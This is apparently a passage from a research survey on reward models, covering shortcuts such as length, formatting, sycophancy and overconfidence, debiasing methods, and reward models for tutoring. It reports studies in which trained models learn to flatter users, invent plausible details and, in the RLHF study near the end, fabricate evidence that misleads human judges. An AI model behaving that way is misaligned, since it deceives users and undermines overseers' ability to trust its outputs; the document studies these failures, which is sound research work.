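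Some annotators in Community Alignment explained their choices in writing, but the method did not use these explanations. The explanations matched at least one of the features active in the pair 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for randomly chosen inactive features.

### What the seven datasets contain

The way developers generate answers limits what annotators can teach a reward model. PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM drew its answers from 21 language models, and these answers differ mainly in style, tone and whether they engage with a topic such as abortion. Community Alignment asked a single model for four answers with diverse values, and its answers differ more in substance, for example in whether they offer practical steps or advice about mindset. A reward model trained on PRISM would have fewer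 chances to learn people's preferences about substance, however carefully the annotators chose.

The expressed preferences differ even more. The table shows how much some features change an answer's win rate, in percentage points, when length stays the same.

| Dataset | What the answer does | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
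| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions | −8 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | +10 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

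Annotators for HH-RLHF preferred answers that turned down harmful requests, while voters on Chatbot Arena voted against refusals more strongly than against anything else. In the pairs where refusal was most pronounced, one answer rightly refused a toxic request, the other often complied, and voters overwhelmingly chose the one that didn't refuse. Flippant jokes help an answer on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Developers often train one reward model on several datasets, and these conflicting preferences would then push its scores in opposite directions.

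Across the datasets, annotators generally like direct, relevant answers and prefer structured formatting to plain paragraphs. In Community Alignment, writing paragraphs instead of bullet points lowers the win rate by 48 points.

The result for sustainability illustrates the identification problem. Annotators in Community Alignment strongly avoided answers that mentioned sustainability, though 75 percent of them described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. Judging by the examples, they probably disliked mentions that were irrelevant to the question. In one example, a user asked for a stylish outfit for a formal event, and the rejected answer began by saying that sustainability should come first. But a reward model could learn to penalize any mention of sustainability, and it would then mark down a good answer to someone who had asked about it.

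Movva and colleagues caution that their features correlate with annotators' choices but may not have caused them. They add that a reward model can learn a feature whether or not it caused the choices, since the model's training also depends only on correlation.

They also found that annotators have different preferences. A second regression gave each annotator their own weight β for each feature. The weight for paragraphs over lists varied the most, with an average of −0.37 and a standard deviation of 0.42. This implies that about 18 percent of annotators prefer paragraphs, although the dataset as a whole strongly favours lists. Adjusting this one weight using up to 16 of an annotator's conversations improved predictions of that person's other choices by only about 1 percent. The researchers adjusted only formatting because tailoring answers to someone's politics could create an echo chamber.

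### Length, formatting and agreement with the user

Reward models often give long answers high scores regardless of how helpful they are, as *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) notes. Singhal and colleagues drew attention to length in a 2023 study, *A Long Way to Go*. The same year, Sharma and colleagues showed that reward models often give higher scores to answers that agree with the user than to correct ones, a behaviour known as sycophancy.

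A 2024 blog post, *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, gives cruder examples from a small reward model trained on HH-RLHF. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its score, as did telling the user that they were right and the model was wrong. Web addresses lowered the score so much that a made-up link did worse than an irrelevant fact about Paris. A reader then searched the training data and found "https://" in only the preferred answer in 199 pairs and in only the rejected answer in 940. The rule "reject the answer with the link" is therefore right for 83 percent of those pairs, much like the length rule in the example of 100 explanations.

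Later researchers have measured shortcuts with counterfactual pairs, in which the two answers differ in one feature and are otherwise as similar as possible. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they had a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewritten versions so that side effects of the rewriting would affect both. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

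On average, the reward models disagreed with the majority of people on 39.4 percent of these pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed more than half the time. Disagreement was lowest for list formatting, at about 15 percent, because people also preferred the lists. Whether a preference for lists is a shortcut therefore depends partly on whether lists help readers or only please them.

The reward models' training data contained the same patterns in weaker form. When only one of two answers used a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5 percent of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4 percent, which a Bradley–Terry model would represent as a score difference of only about 0.18. But if two answers are otherwise equal, even that difference makes the model pick the one with more jargon every time. A high rate in this experiment therefore means that a reward model favours a feature consistently,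 but the preference may still be weak.

### Newer reward models

Some developers have overcorrected for reward models' preference for long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the one that then led the RewardBench 2 benchmark. For each school mathematics problem, they compared a wrong answer with a correct answer of about the same length (171 words on average) and with a wordier version of the correct answer (477 words). An older model favoured wordiness. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to prevent this, scored the wrong answer above the correct one more often when the correct one was wordy.

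Expressions of doubt also lowered scores. All five models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure". When the correct answer expressed doubt, accuracy fell by 22.6 percent on average. A policy trained to maximize these scores would learn to sound confident.

To test for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues kept only questions for which a reward model gave the right answer the highest score. They then added a suggested answer to the user's question and checked whether the model's top choice agreed with the suggestion.

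| Reward model | Agrees when the user is wrong | Agrees when the user is right |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older model) | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | nearly 100% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

In about a quarter of cases, even the best model abandoned an answer it had ranked correctly. A reward model like this would choose the tilt explanation if a pupil only asked why summer comes, but it might favour the campfire explanation if the pupil wrote that summer comes when Earth is closest to the Sun.

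Some shortcuts appear only for certain prompts. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had a language model propose features, test them with counterfactual pairs and refine the most promising ones. They counted a feature as a bias if the reward model favoured it and a strong LLM judge did not. Skywork-V2-8B, the leading reward model Fein and colleagues also tested, favoured bold type across a broad mix of prompts but favoured lists only when users asked for how-to guides. When users asked about events that never happened, inventing plausible details raised an answer's score by 2.52 on average. A lead of that size corresponds to a 93 percent chance of winning under the Bradley–Terry formula, but the judge preferred the invented version only 16 percent of the time.

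After a typo turned up in one sampled answer, the search also tested spelling mistakes, repeated words and extra spaces. The mistakes and repetitions lowered the score, but putting three spaces between words raised it for many conversational prompts. Annotators seem unlikely to have chosen answers for their triple spacing, so this may be an accident of how the network turns text into a score.

Some of a reward model's preferences also come from the language model it was built from. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found significant differences among ten leading open reward models along several dimensions of human value, and traced them to pretraining. Cleaning up the comparisons might therefore leave some biases in place.

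### Examining a trained reward model

Counterfactual pairs can also explain individual scores. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to read two answers and suggest why a reward model scored one higher. To test each suggestion, a rewriter adds the suggested feature to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. If the suggestion is right, the first score should rise and the second should fall. For the campfire explanation, the suggestion might be "uses a friendly comparison". Adding a friendly comparison to the tilt explanation should then raise its score, and removing the campfire from the campfire explanation should lower its score.

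The explainer first imitates explanations written by GPT-4o. It then trains on its own suggestions, learning to prefer those that passed both tests over those that didn't. Across three reward models, 38 to 48 percent of the trained explainer's suggestions passed both tests, compared with 35 to 38 percent of GPT-4o's. More than half of the trained explainer's suggestions still failed, though many of them probably sounded convincing.

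In one reward model, He and colleagues identified six features that could raise scores without improving an answer:

- padding
- polished or technical wording
- repeating the user's own details
- mentioning neighbouring topics
- sounding decisive
- adding precise-looking ranges of uncertainty

The last one seems to conflict with the finding that doubt lowers scores, but "I'm not entirely sure" sounds weak, while "80–90% confidence" sounds expert. The paper's example adds that range to a forecast, though nothing in the question supports it.

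Another approach is to build the reward model out of readable parts. For their *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) train a sparse autoencoder on hidden states from the middle of a language model, discard the later layers and score each answer by a weighted sum of features:

score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_M z_M

Each z is the strength of one feature in the answer, and each w is that feature's weight, learned from comparisons. Only about 0.3 percent of the features are active for any answer, so a person can see which ones contributed to the score. One feature, which GPT-4o labelled as harmful actions and advice, has a negative weight. Multiplying the weight of a safety feature by a constant raised the scores of safe answers to dangerous requests and barely changed other scores. The readable design doesn't seem to reduce accuracy. The 4-billion-parameter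 version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for a conventional model trained on the same preference data.

The labels can be misleading, however. GPT-4o described one positively weighted feature as "ethical considerations", but the passages that activate it include a stock closing line inviting the user to ask more questions. A developer who trusted the label might think the model rewards ethics when it partly rewards politeness. Another limit is that, in the 2024 blog post, removing the features that seemed responsible for a high score usually left part of the score difference unexplained.

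*Multi-Domain Explainability of Preferences* (Calderon, Ein-Dor and Reichart, 2025) compared people, reward models and LLM judges using the same set of concepts. A language model proposed concepts such as clarity and expertise, then assessed which answer in a pair showed more of each concept. A regression estimated how much each concept mattered, with some weights shared across eight domains and others specific to one, such as food or law. Clarity, authority and confidence had large weights for people. Accuracy and factuality were among the top concepts for GPT-4o but had no weight for people.

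This result is worrying if we want reward models to recognise true explanations. Calderon and colleagues suggest that people without expertise choose answers that sound knowledgeable because they can't check the content. Most of the human choices were Reddit upvotes, which may reflect different preferences from careful annotation. The regression also pushes small weights to zero, so it could give the weight for accuracy to an overlapping concept, such as expertise, even if people care about accuracy.

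To test whether the concepts matter, Calderon and colleagues told other language models to write answers with a judge's four most important concepts in mind. With Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge and GPT-4o mini as the writer, the judge preferred these answers to ordinary ones 86 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for answers written with four random concepts. With a reward model called QRM as the judge, the figures were 55 and 44 percent. The researchers still say their method isn't causal, because it doesn't separate a concept's effect from the effects of other things that occur with it.

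### Removing a shortcut from the score

If a shortcut corresponds to a simple pattern in the hidden state, a developer can remove it without retraining. To remove length, Fein and colleagues averaged the hidden states of wordy correct answers and subtracted the average for concise correct answers to the same questions. The difference, scaled to have length one, is a direction p. They then removed the part of each new answer's hidden state h that lies along this direction:

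h_new = h − (p · h) p

The final layer scores what remains of the hidden state after p is removed. Because the score is a weighted sum of the hidden state, removing p from the final layer's weights instead would give the same score. *BiasReducer* (2026) edits only those weights to reduce the influence of attributes such as length, confidence and sycophancy.

In the older model that favoured wordiness, the correlation between length and score on RewardBench 2 fell from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy across the five models hardly changed, going from 70.1 to 69.3 percent. When the reward models picked the best of 64 answers to mathematics problems, the correction modestly raised the share of correct picks, from 62.1 to 62.8 percent.

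When Fein and colleagues tried the same operation on sycophancy, they couldn't reduce agreement with users who were wrong without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other problems. Agreeing with the user is often correct, and the network seems to represent agreement and correctness in overlapping ways. Correcting for length could cause a similar problem with explanations. A ten-year-old may need an extra sentence about what an axis is, but if the correction treats all extra words alike, that sentence won't raise the explanation's score.

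### Changing the training data

Counterfactual pairs can train reward models as well as test them. Bharadwaj and colleagues added pairs in which the answer with the exaggerated feature was marked as worse, then trained their reward models further. The models' disagreement with the majority of people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent of pairs, and their general accuracy held steady.

He and colleagues inserted the features their explainer had found into answers that people had rejected. They left the preferred answers unchanged, so the reward model had to learn to score them higher even when the rejected answers looked more polished. They also trained each model on an equal amount of ordinary preference data, to see how much of any improvement came from additional training alone. The table shows scores on RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to superficial features.

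| Reward model | Before | More ordinary data | Targeted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| Skywork (1.7 billion parameters) | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |

The targeted pairs did best for all three models, but ordinary data alone produced more than half of each gain. Using targeted pairs also requires someone to decide which features are superficial. For example, an uncertainty range is valuable when the evidence supports it but superficial when a model has made it up. If such ranges always appear in the worse answer of the training pairs, the reward model could learn to penalize supported ranges as well as invented ones.

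Relabelling changes the recorded choices. Movva and colleagues took the 1,000 Chatbot Arena pairs in which their refusal feature was strongest and swapped the winner and the loser. A reward model trained on the original votes scored 8.9 percent on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where guessing would get 25 percent. A model trained after the swap scored 46.2 percent, still less than half, with no significant loss on other subjects. The original model had evidently learned a strong preference for unsafe answers from a small number of choices. But the improvement came from overruling the voters. Few people would object to that for clearly toxic requests, but it would be harder to justify whenever a developer disagreed with annotators about tone or politics.

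Developers can also deal with a shortcut before they collect any choices, by balancing the answers so that the shortcut doesn't predict which one is better. In the example of 100 explanations, discarding 80 of the pairs in which the better explanation is longer would leave ten pairs of each kind, and length would no longer predict quality. This would throw away most of the data, so it would be better to write more pairs in which the short explanation is the good one. Developers would also need to balance features other than length. If someone cut the campfire explanation to the length of the tilt explanation, it would still be friendlier.

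## Can a reward model learn what makes an explanation good?

A reward model that ignores length and friendliness still has to learn what makes an explanation good. Truth isn't enough, because a true explanation can still fail to help its reader. Researchers have tried to spell out what else a good explanation needs, and several teams have trained reward models to recognise those qualities. Some of these models judge tutors' replies better than general reward models many times their size. A harder problem is that people often like explanations that don't help them.

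### What a good explanation needs

In *Rubrik's Cube*, Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues (2025) drew on psychology, education and computer science to write a general rubric for explanations. An evaluator first classifies the explanation by what it contains. A commentary states a choice and gives a reason for it, a justification adds evidence, and an argument also adds emotional appeals or qualifiers. The evaluator then answers up to eight yes-or-no questions about quality. Every explanation should be grammatical, well worded, cohesive, coherent, concise and appropriate to its audience. The evidence in a justification should also be plausible, and an argument should make its stance clear.

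The team tried the rubric on explanations that people and six language models had written for their answers to multiple-choice questions. Two human evaluators agreed closely. On a measure the team designed for this rubric, their agreement was 0.86 for the type of explanation and 0.88 for the detailed questions. The evaluators found few bad explanations. The language models' bad explanations were nearly always too wordy, while people's mostly lacked coherence.

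None of the eight questions is directly about whether the explanation is true. The team deliberately kept explanations of wrong answers, so a well-written defence of a mistake could pass. The campfire explanation is too long to pass, but a shorter version might do well because its evidence is plausible.

Research on tutoring sets a different standard, because a tutor's explanation is supposed to change what a particular student thinks. Macina, Daheim and colleagues (2025), in *MathTutorBench*, take four principles from this research:

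- The tutor guides the student toward the right answer and says nothing false.
- The tutor uses hints and questions instead of giving the answer away.
- The tutor finds the student's mistake and first lets the student try to correct it.
- The tutor doesn't give too much information at once.

If a pupil says that summer comes when Earth is closest to the Sun, even the tilt explanation is a poor reply by these principles, because it gives the answer away and never mentions the pupil's mistake. A tutor might do better to ask what season it is in Australia in July. A pupil who knows the answer is winter then has a fact that distance can't explain. *Rubrik's Cube* wouldn't count this question as an explanation, because it gives no reason. So annotators who don't know what an explanation is for may use quite different standards to choose between two replies.

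### A filter trained on people's verdicts

Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021) made an early attempt to learn these judgements in *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*. They gave GPT-3 questions and their correct answers, and had it write five explanations for each. Some questions tested common sense, and others asked whether one sentence follows from another. Three annotators then accepted or rejected each explanation. The researchers trained a filter with 3 billion parameters to predict these verdicts and used it to pick one of the five explanations for each question. A pick counted as a success only if all three annotators had accepted it. The filter served the same purpose as a reward model, though it learned from verdicts on single explanations instead of comparisons.

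| How the explanation was picked | Common-sense questions | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 30.6% | 14.7% |
| By GPT-3's own probability | 52.0% | 32.0% |
| By a filter that saw only the explanation | 47.3% | 30.9% |
| By the full filter | 59.9% | 38.7% |
| Best possible pick | 82.0% | 52.4% |

The filter in the third row wasn't given the question, so it couldn't check whether an explanation fitted it and had to rely on how the explanation read. It still did far better than chance. Including the question added 12.6 points for common sense and 7.8 for the sentence pairs, so the full filter had learned something about whether an explanation supports its answer, but much of its success could have come from style.

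The annotators often disagreed. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.34 and 0.39 on the two kinds of question, where 1 means people always agree and 0 means they agree only as often as expected by chance. Acceptance correlated more with good grammar (0.31) than with factual accuracy (0.17), and hardly at all with whether the explanation said anything new (0.05).

Where the filter's picks differed from the explanations GPT-3 wrote by default, they contained more new information and gave more support to the answer. But annotators rated them as less factual on the common-sense questions, so training on acceptance had apparently reduced accuracy somewhat. The filter also had an easier task than a reward model for the seasons would have, because GPT-3 always had the right answer when it wrote an explanation.

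To check that the filter had not just learned the habits of the annotators whose judgments it was trained on, Wiegreffe and colleagues had a new group judge the test explanations for the sentence pairs. The success rate fell from 38.7 to 35.0 percent, but the new group was stricter, and the best possible rate also fell, from 52.4 to 46.4 percent. With both groups, the filter reached about three-quarters of the best possible rate.

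### Telling expert tutors from novices

Macina and colleagues wanted a reward model that could judge tutors' replies to students who had made mistakes in mathematics. Much of their training data came from MRBench, a collection of replies by people and language models that annotators had rated on eight qualities, such as whether the reply locates the mistake and whether it gives the answer away. For each pair of replies to the same student, the team marked the one with more desirable qualities as preferred, so the annotators never chose between two replies themselves.

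The test used 482 pairs of replies from real online tutoring. Each pair contained a novice tutor's reply and an expert teacher's revision of it. A reward model with 1.5 billion parameters scored the expert's reply higher in 84 percent of pairs. LLM judges, including one with 70 billion parameters, chose the expert's reply in less than 70 percent of pairs, even when their prompts stated the tutoring principles. Two general reward models that score well on RewardBench did only slightly better than guessing.

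The kind of training data mattered more than the amount. The reward model reached only 60 percent with 22,000 artificial pairs made from step-by-step solutions, but 80 percent with 4,500 pairs from MRBench. Adding conversations in which human teachers tutored simulated students raised that to 84 percent.

General reward models probably fail here because someone who asks a chatbot a question usually wants the answer, while a tutor often has good reason to withhold it. Being good at mathematics doesn't help much with tutoring. When Macina and colleagues used their reward model to evaluate language models, Qwen2.5-Math solved 88 percent of a set of word problems, but its replies to students beat those of human teachers only 6 percent of the time. LearnLM, a model built for tutoring, solved 94 percent of the problems, and its replies beat the teachers' 64 percent of the time.

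Politeness may be part of the difference. *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (Abdulsalam and Aroyehun, 2025) analysed 2,444 replies by experts, novices and seven language models. Among replies to the same student, annotators gave higher ratings to those that pressed the student to check an answer or explain their reasoning, and lower ratings to more polite ones. The language models' replies were longer and more polite than the experts' and generally pressed students less, although the larger models came close to the experts in overall quality. These are correlations, and rudeness presumably doesn't make a tutor better. But a reward model that raises an answer's score for "Thank you. No problem!" is rewarding a trait that annotators tended to rate lower in tutors.

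### Harder comparisons between tutors' replies

The 84 percent figure may overstate performance, since many of the novices had written little more than "try again" or "check your answer". Petukhova and Kochmar (2026) made this criticism in *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* and built a harder test. They also objected to counting all eight qualities equally, because locating a mistake surely matters more than an encouraging tone.

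They first gave each quality a weight, based on their own reading of the replies, and added up the weighted ratings. Four annotators then compared pairs of replies, mostly ones with similar totals. After discussing their choices, the annotators agreed on what mattered, from most to least important:

1. The reply is factually correct and relevant.
2. It identifies the mistake, at least implicitly, and shows where it is.
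3. It guides the student step by step and makes clear what to do next.
4. It addresses the student's central misunderstanding.
5. It doesn't reveal the final answer.
6. It is clear and coherent.

On the pairs they all judged, the annotators' agreement was 0.72 on Fleiss' kappa, another measure on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Their agreement was perfect when the weighted totals were far apart and 0.62 when they were close. Evidently, people can agree fairly well about good tutoring, and the annotators here agreed much better than those in the 2021 study did about acceptable explanations. Having a narrower task and discussing it probably helped the tutoring annotators agree.

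In one of the cases where the annotators disagreed with the weighted totals, a student had worked out 6 × 9 + 2 as 99. One reply, with a total of 4.55, reminded the student to multiply before adding. Another, with a total of only 3.30, said "Great try!" and asked what the student's first step had been. The annotators preferred the second because it guided the student. Adding before multiplying would have given 66, so the first reply explains at most part of the mistake, while asking about the first step might reveal what went wrong. The choice doesn't follow neatly from the annotators' own list, which puts identifying the mistake above guidance, so they seem to have known things about good tutoring that the list left out.

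To teach a reward model these qualities one at a time, Petukhova and Kochmar had Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite replies so that one quality became better or worse. Other researchers use similar counterfactual pairs to keep reward models from relying on shortcuts, but here the feature that changes is one the model should learn. Two people checked a sample and agreed with the intended order in 97 and 92 percent of cases. The table shows pairwise accuracy on the annotators' choices.

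| Judge | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|
| Prompted LLM judges (three models, four prompts) | 58–66% |
| Skywork-V2-8B, a general reward model | 64% |
| RewardAnything-8B, given a written principle | 68% |
| Macina and colleagues' reward model (1.5 billion parameters) | 69% |
| New model (0.5 billion), trained on the weighted totals | 68% |
| The same, with added pairs that improve how a reply identifies the mistake | 74% |

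The model from *MathTutorBench* fell to 69 percent here, even though it may have seen some of these replies in training. Both it and the new model scored 83 percent on a set of novice and expert pairs, so that test was easier and couldn't show which model was better.

The small model's ten-point lead over a model 16 times its size is impressive, but its score of 74 percent is probably somewhat high. Petukhova and Kochmar tried many combinations of training data and compared them on the same 414 test pairs, and the best of many results is usually partly luck. Models with 1.5 and 2 billion parameters each scored 70 percent when trained on the winning combination, and the small model scored 69 percent when trained on all the rewritten pairs together. The LLM judges in the table were GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and today's models might do better.

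The RewardAnything model takes a written description of a good answer along with the answers themselves. Given two sentences about good tutoring and no tutoring examples, it did as well as the small model did after training on 2,979 comparisons.

The four annotators all had degrees in computer science or language processing, and the paper doesn't describe them as teachers. Petukhova and Kochmar say that teachers with other philosophies, or students, might rank the qualities differently.

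### Training a policy to teach

A reward model that judges explanations well might still be a poor training signal. Garrod, Ince and colleagues (2026), in *Edu-QuRating*, tested this with scores for educational quality. They had GPT-4.1-mini choose the better of two passages from educational web pages, using separate written rubrics for factual accuracy, engagement, clear structure and several other qualities. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 200,000 of these pairs to score single passages. Its scores matched GPT-4.1-mini's choices on 91.7 percent of new pairs. No person made these choices, so the figure measures how well the model copies an LLM judge and is only weak evidence that either recognises good teaching.

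The team then used the scores to train a small policy, Qwen3-4B, on about 1,000 requests that teachers of early reading might make. Another LLM judge provided a second reward by comparing each answer with a high-quality example and giving points for similar length, similar formatting and following the instructions as closely as the example did. After training, Gemini 3 Flash compared the trained policy's answers with the original policy's on 73 new requests. The table shows how often it preferred the trained policy's answers.

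| Reward used in training | Teaching quality | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Match with a good example | 68.2% | 64.9% |
| Educational scores | 77.7% | 40.5% |
| Both | 81.1% | 68.2% |

With the educational scores alone, the policy's answers taught better but followed instructions worse. If a teacher asked for three lesson objectives of under 12 words each, the policy might have written a lively, well-organised lesson that ignored the limit. This is probably because the scoring model learned from web pages, which aren't written to anyone's instructions, so it couldn't learn whether a text does what someone asked. Garrod and colleagues point out that their test doesn't establish the cause. The second reward solved the problem with no apparent loss of teaching quality.

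With only 73 requests, each percentage is uncertain by roughly five points, so the rise from 77.7 to 81.1 could easily be due to chance. The change in instruction following is too large to be explained that way. The gain in teaching quality is harder to interpret because the judge's criteria overlapped with the ones the policy had trained on. The policy clearly learned to meet the criteria, but no teacher or child tried the materials.

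### Do people prefer explanations that help them?

In all of this work, a person or an automated system judged whether an explanation looked good, but nobody checked whether it improved a reader's understanding. Other experiments have measured people's accuracy separately from their approval and found that the two can diverge.

The clearest case is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). The team trained a policy, based on the small model Llama 2 7B, to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers. The reward model had learned from votes on Chatbot Arena. The team then showed 35 people the passage, two possible answers and the policy's argument, and gave them three minutes to decide which answer was right, with bonuses for correct decisions.

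After training, people accepted the policy's answers 9.4 percentage points more often, but the answers were hardly more accurate. People's error rate in judging the answers rose from 40.8 to 48.2 percent. On questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, people accepted 46.7 percent of its answers before training and 70.2 percent after. The policy had learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to build consistent arguments for false conclusions, although no one had designed the reward to encourage this.

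Better annotation didn't prevent people from accepting more wrong answers. In a second version, the reward model learned from people who had judged arguments of this kind without a time limit, but the share of wrong answers that people accepted still rose from 41.0 to 65.1 percent.

Wen and colleagues found a similar pattern in programming when they imitated how people check code by rewarding programs for passing the two simplest tests. People given ten minutes per program became worse at spotting faulty ones, and their error rate rose from 31.3 to 45.7 percent.

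The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is more than most people can read in three minutes. Because of the time limits, the experiment concerns readers who can't check everything, like many people who ask a chatbot for an explanation.

Length can mislead readers even when no policy has been trained to please them. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2024) reports that people overestimated how accurate a language model's answers were, especially when they saw its default explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If annotators respond to length the same way, a reward model that favours longer explanations is predicting their choices correctly, and the error is in the choices it learned from.

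As a remedy, the researchers in the same experiments reworded the explanations to reflect how confident the language model actually was. People then judged the model's reliability more accurately and got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Unfortunately, the reward models tested by Fein and colleagues gave lower scores to expressions of doubt.

People can also prefer an explanation that couldn't be true. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) had people and language models rate explanations of why a system had recommended something. People's favourites included claims about the user's tastes and the system's workings that could not have been true, while the language models preferred explanations based only on the user's history. Both tended to rate longer explanations higher, with correlations of 0.46 for people and 0.51 for language models.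 Replacing human annotators with LLM judges might therefore fix the preference for untrue claims but not the preference for length.

People's confidence is a poor guide as well. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people checked factual claims with retrieved evidence, a language model's explanation or both. Their confidence averaged above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 even when their verdict was wrong. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) varied the style of explanation and found no evidence that style much affected how well people's confidence matched their accuracy.

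Giving an explanation may not always help. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) studied programs that explain their actions by their goals and beliefs. A contrastive explanation gives the reason the program did one thing instead of another, which makes it much shorter than a full explanation. Winikoff found some evidence that people preferred contrastive explanations and trusted the program more after reading them. But the study found no clear benefit from giving explanations, and in some situations a full explanation was worse than none.

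Other experiments found that people liked the explanations that helped them. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, with help from an AI system that was right 60 percent of the time on its own. They got 72.5 percent right with explanations by a language model, 55.5 percent with explanations by experts, and 48.5 percent with only the system's answer. They also rated the language model's explanations highest for clarity, trust and how well they felt they understood. Even so, when the system was wrong, they recovered from its mistake less than half the time.

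Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, measured understanding by asking people to predict what a simulated robot would do next. People predicted more accurately with the team's explanations and preferred them to the alternatives. But they had trouble noticing when an explanation contained invented facts.

The good cases may differ from the bad ones in whether readers could check what they read. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, and a reader can follow an explanation back to the text. The readers of the long passages had no time to check, and the people rating recommendations had no way to. The experiments differ in many other respects, so this is only a guess. If it is right, annotators' choices are most useful for explanations they could have checked themselves. That excludes many of the explanations people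 most need, such as those that rely on facts a pupil can't easily check, like how far Earth is from the Sun in July.

### Rewarding what the student does next

If approval is unreliable, a developer could reward an explanation for its effect. Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-Based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, did this for mathematics tutoring. They collected several possible replies to a student from human tutors and language models, and scored each one:

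score = λ × (chance that the student's next answer is correct) + (1 − λ) × (rubric score)

A separate model estimated the chance that the student would answer correctly, based on the conversation so far and the skills that the tutor's question required. GPT-4o produced the rubric score by checking whether the reply was accurate, found the error, offered a hint, withheld the final answer, encouraged the student and helped them make progress. The team weighted the two parts equally (λ = 0.5). When two replies' scores differed by more than 0.1, the team used them as a comparison and marked the higher-scoring reply as preferred. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on these comparisons with direct preference optimization.

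The estimated chance that the student would answer correctly was 0.65 after the trained policy's replies, compared with 0.49 after GPT-4o's and 0.45 after the human tutors'. On the rubric, the policy scored 9.37 out of 10, almost the same as GPT-4o.

One example shows how the policy did it. In a math problem, Chloe buys strawberries at $50 a dozen and sells them at $30 for half a dozen. A student forgot to subtract the cost of the strawberries. The human tutor pointed this out and told the student to try again, and the estimated chance was 0.33. GPT-4o worked out the profit on half a dozen and asked for the total, which raised the estimate to 0.59. The trained policy asked what $50 divided by 2 is, and the estimate was 0.84.

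Scarlatos and colleagues found that the policy raised its score mainly by asking for smaller, more concrete steps. Breaking a problem into steps can be excellent teaching, but a tutor who wants a correct next answer can always ask an easier question, and the easiest questions teach nothing. The rubric partly guards against this. When the team set λ to 1, so that only the student's answer counted, the rubric score fell, and the estimated chance of a correct answer was no higher than when λ was 0.75.

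A larger weakness is that the tutors never taught real students. GPT-3.5 played the students in the original conversations, and the model that estimated their next answers was used both to compute the reward and to measure the main result. Two university students compared the tutors' replies on 50 occasions. On average, they ranked the trained policy as the tutor most likely to lead a student to a correct answer. However, their rankings barely agreed (0.06 on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical order), so it is doubtful that people can make this prediction at all.

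*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to a different task and tested it on people. Volunteers read short texts and decided whether a person or a language model had written each one. An explanation beside each text described which features to look for but gave no verdict. Over four months, 2,452 volunteers made 21,263 decisions. With explanations from leading language models, they were right 51.3 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The models were good at the task, so their explanations did not pass on what the models could detect.

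The team used these decisions to train a reward model of an unusual kind. It consists of five small networks on top of a frozen language model, and it predicts what a reader will decide after seeing a given text and explanation. On new texts it predicted 71 percent of individual decisions. If q is the predicted chance that the reader decides correctly, the reward is:

reward = 1 + log q, but never less than −5

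An explanation that gives readers a 90 percent chance of being right gets a reward of 0.89, one that leaves them at 50 percent gets 0.31, and one that misleads nine readers in ten gets −1.30. The logarithm makes the penalty for misleading explanations much larger than the reward for very helpful ones. The reward does not depend on whether readers like the explanation.

In a randomised experiment, people who saw explanations from the trained policy were right 63.7 percent of the time. This beat the other training methods by 8 to 12 percent. One of those methods trained the same kind of policy on an LLM judge's preferences between explanations, which is close to how developers usually improve a chatbot. Shu and colleagues also cite earlier work by Buçinca and colleagues, in which people gave the worst ratings to the design that most helped their decisions.

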